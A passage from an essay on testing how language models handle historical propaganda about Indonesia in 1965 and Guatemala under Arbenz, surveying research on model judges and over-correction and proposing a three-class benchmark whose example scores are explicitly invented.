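Models also often fail to disregard a source when told to. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable text and told them to ignore the unreliable one. In trials that used Reddit as the unreliable source, it still influenced 57 to 87 percent of the summaries. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models are also less likely to challenge a false statement that the user attributes to a textbook than one attributed to a friend. Trusting a textbook more is usually sensible, but it would be a mistake with an Indonesian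 schoolbook from the Suharto years.

Researchers have studied over-correction less, but *SWARM* (2026) provides some evidence that models are prone to it. People labeled search results by whether they supported Russian propaganda, and researchers compared the models' labels with theirs. The models often flagged documents that discussed a propaganda topic factually. A model that makes this mistake might well flag a historian's article on Arbenz's communist friends. Judging documents by their publisher was also unreliable. A blocklist of suspect websites missed 251 documents that supported the propaganda, 69 percent of which were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organizations or fact-checkers.

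### How far to trust model judges

Most of these tests use language models as judges because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. A panel of three seems safer than one judge, but the three may make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and ten judges count as ten. In the main experiment ρ was about 0.21, so ten judges counted as about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges.

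In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found the same problem in a panel of nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and its best member did about as well alone. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of human readers 91 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong. As with Barnett's chicken-sexers, the judgments were not independent, even though the models had not copied one another.

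Neither study used historical questions, and calculating n_eff for the HistoricalMisinfo judges would require a set of answers whose correct grades are known. The three judges agreed on 78 percent of their yes-or-no verdicts, but on the four-point scale they gave the same rating only 59 percent of the time. The choice of judge also changed the results. One judge failed 8 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's neutral answers, while another failed 28 percent of them. When users requested the distorted account, two judges failed GPT-4.1 mini less often than Qwen3 32B, but the third, Gemma 3, failed it more often.

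Researchers usually validate a model judge by comparing its scores with people's, but the result depends on which people they choose. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but each one's correlation with the human average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Researchers who test models' answers about 1965 should therefore state who checked the judges. People who wrote Indonesia's new national history might grade the answers differently from foreign specialists.

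### A proposed test with three classes of claim

The following design is a proposal. Nobody has run it, and the scores in the examples are invented. It asks about three classes of claim that appeared in state propaganda:

- Refuted claims, such as the story that Gerwani women mutilated the generals.
- True claims that propagandists also used, such as Arbenz's close ties to Guatemala's communists.
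- Open claims, such as the claim that the PKI's leadership as a whole knew of the kidnappings in advance.

A claim belongs in the open class only if historians who have seen the available evidence disagree about it. Rival stories alone are not enough. Indoleft's *Culture Minister Fadli Zon claims no evidence Suharto involved in 1965 genocide* (2025) lists several versions of who was behind the September 30th Movement, including the PKI, a conflict within the army and the CIA, but some have much stronger evidence than others.

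The tester asks about each claim under three conditions. In the first, the model gets no document and has to rely on what it learned in training. In the second, it gets a newspaper article from the period. In the third, it gets the same article and a later historical account. For the mutilation story, that account would describe the autopsies. For Arbenz, it would confirm his ties to local communists but reject the claim that Moscow controlled him. A model may wrongly reject all of the propaganda about him because historians have corrected part of it. For an open claim, the later account would describe the historians' disagreement.

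Each question appears in English and in the local language (Spanish for Guatemala, Indonesian for Indonesia). With 20 claims in each class, this makes 60 × 3 × 2 = 360 questions. For each one, the model must give a verdict of "true", "false" or "unsettled" and explain where the claim came from.

### Four scores and a worked example

The test reports four scores for each condition and language:

- Accuracy is the share of refuted and true claims on which the model reaches the right verdict.
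- Provenance is an average over all answers, where an answer gets 1 if it correctly identifies who made the claim and when, 0 if it gives no source, and −1 if it gives a wrong or invented one.
- Uncertainty is the share of open claims that the model calls unsettled, minus the share of refuted and true claims that it calls unsettled.
- Over-correction is the share of true claims that the model calls false. Lower is better.

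Suppose a careful model sees the 60 claims in English, each with its period article. It calls 18 of the refuted claims false, one unsettled and one true. It calls 16 of the true claims true, two unsettled and two false, and it calls 14 of the open claims unsettled. Its accuracy is (18 + 16) / 40, or 85 percent. Its uncertainty score is 14/20 − 3/40, or 62.5 percent, and its over-correction is 2/20, or 10 percent. If it identifies the source correctly in 40 answers, gives none in 15 and invents one in 5, its provenance score is (40 − 5) / 60, or about 0.58.

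The table compares this model with three that never weigh any evidence.

| Model's habit | Accuracy | Uncertainty | Over-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every claim false | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Calls every claim true | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Calls every claim unsettled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighs each claim | 85% | 62.5% | 10% |

If the test contained only refuted claims, the model that calls everything false would score 100 percent and the careful model 90 percent. A developer who relied on that score would pick a model that denies the Katyn massacre because Goebbels announced it. Adding true claims helps, but a few may not be enough. With 90 refuted claims and 10 true ones, the model that rejects everything would be right 90 percent of the time, while the careful model, with the same success rates as before, would be right 89 percent of the time. A real test could easily end up with such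 a mix, because exposed falsehoods are easier to collect than true claims that propagandists used. Over-correction needs its own score, and a developer who wants a single figure should subtract it as a penalty. Subtracting the whole over-correction score would leave the careful model with 79 percent and the other with −10 percent.

The open class tests for a different mistake, overconfident distrust. A model that distrusts old newspapers may conclude that the PKI's leaders knew nothing about the kidnappings only because the army said they did. Ralph Schoenman made roughly this error in 1966. Such a model could score perfectly on a test with only settled claims.

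### Separating ignorance from distrust

A model may call a true claim false because it knows little about Guatemala or because it distrusts the source. Comparing its answers with and without a supporting article helps to separate the two causes. Suppose a model rejects 2 of the 20 true claims when it has no document and 7 when it has a period article that supports them. The article has then raised over-correction from 10 to 35 percent. Even a report known to be planted should not make the claim it supports much less likely to be true, so this 25-point increase is a fairly direct measure of excessive distrust.

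The same comparison works for refuted claims. If accuracy on them falls from 90 to 60 percent when the model reads the army's newspaper and returns to 90 when it also reads about the autopsies, the model can use a correction but has to be given one. If accuracy stays at 60 percent, better retrieval will not help much.

Any extra text might change an answer, so the test also needs a control. In *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), researchers asked whether names in medieval sources referred to the same person, with no context, the right context, and deliberately mismatched context. Here, an article about an unrelated event could serve as the mismatched context. For the language comparison, Guey and colleagues included the invention of magnetic resonance imaging as a control. Its main claimants all share a language, so any apparent language effect would have been noise. A few claims with no national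 stake could be the equivalent control for Indonesia and Guatemala.

Twenty claims per class would be enough for a trial run but not for ranking models. An over-correction score of 10 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 20 claims and about 2 with 200. Asking each question five times would show how consistent a model is, but more claims would still be needed, because five answers about Arbenz are not independent evidence about how the model treats other subjects.

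Historians have to write the answer key. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* offers a precedent, with country experts scoring eight chatbots in English and local languages, including Spanish and Indonesian. At least two historians should classify each claim separately before comparing their answers, and the key should record their reasons. The key also needs a date, because the next release of files may move a claim out of the open class.

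The fixed verdicts reduce the need for model judges, since a simple program can count them. Model judges would still have to grade provenance, and historians should check a random sample of those grades in each language. Historians should also read some of the full answers, because a model could give the right verdict on the mutilation story and then spend three paragraphs repeating the army's description of it, and none of the four scores would reflect that.
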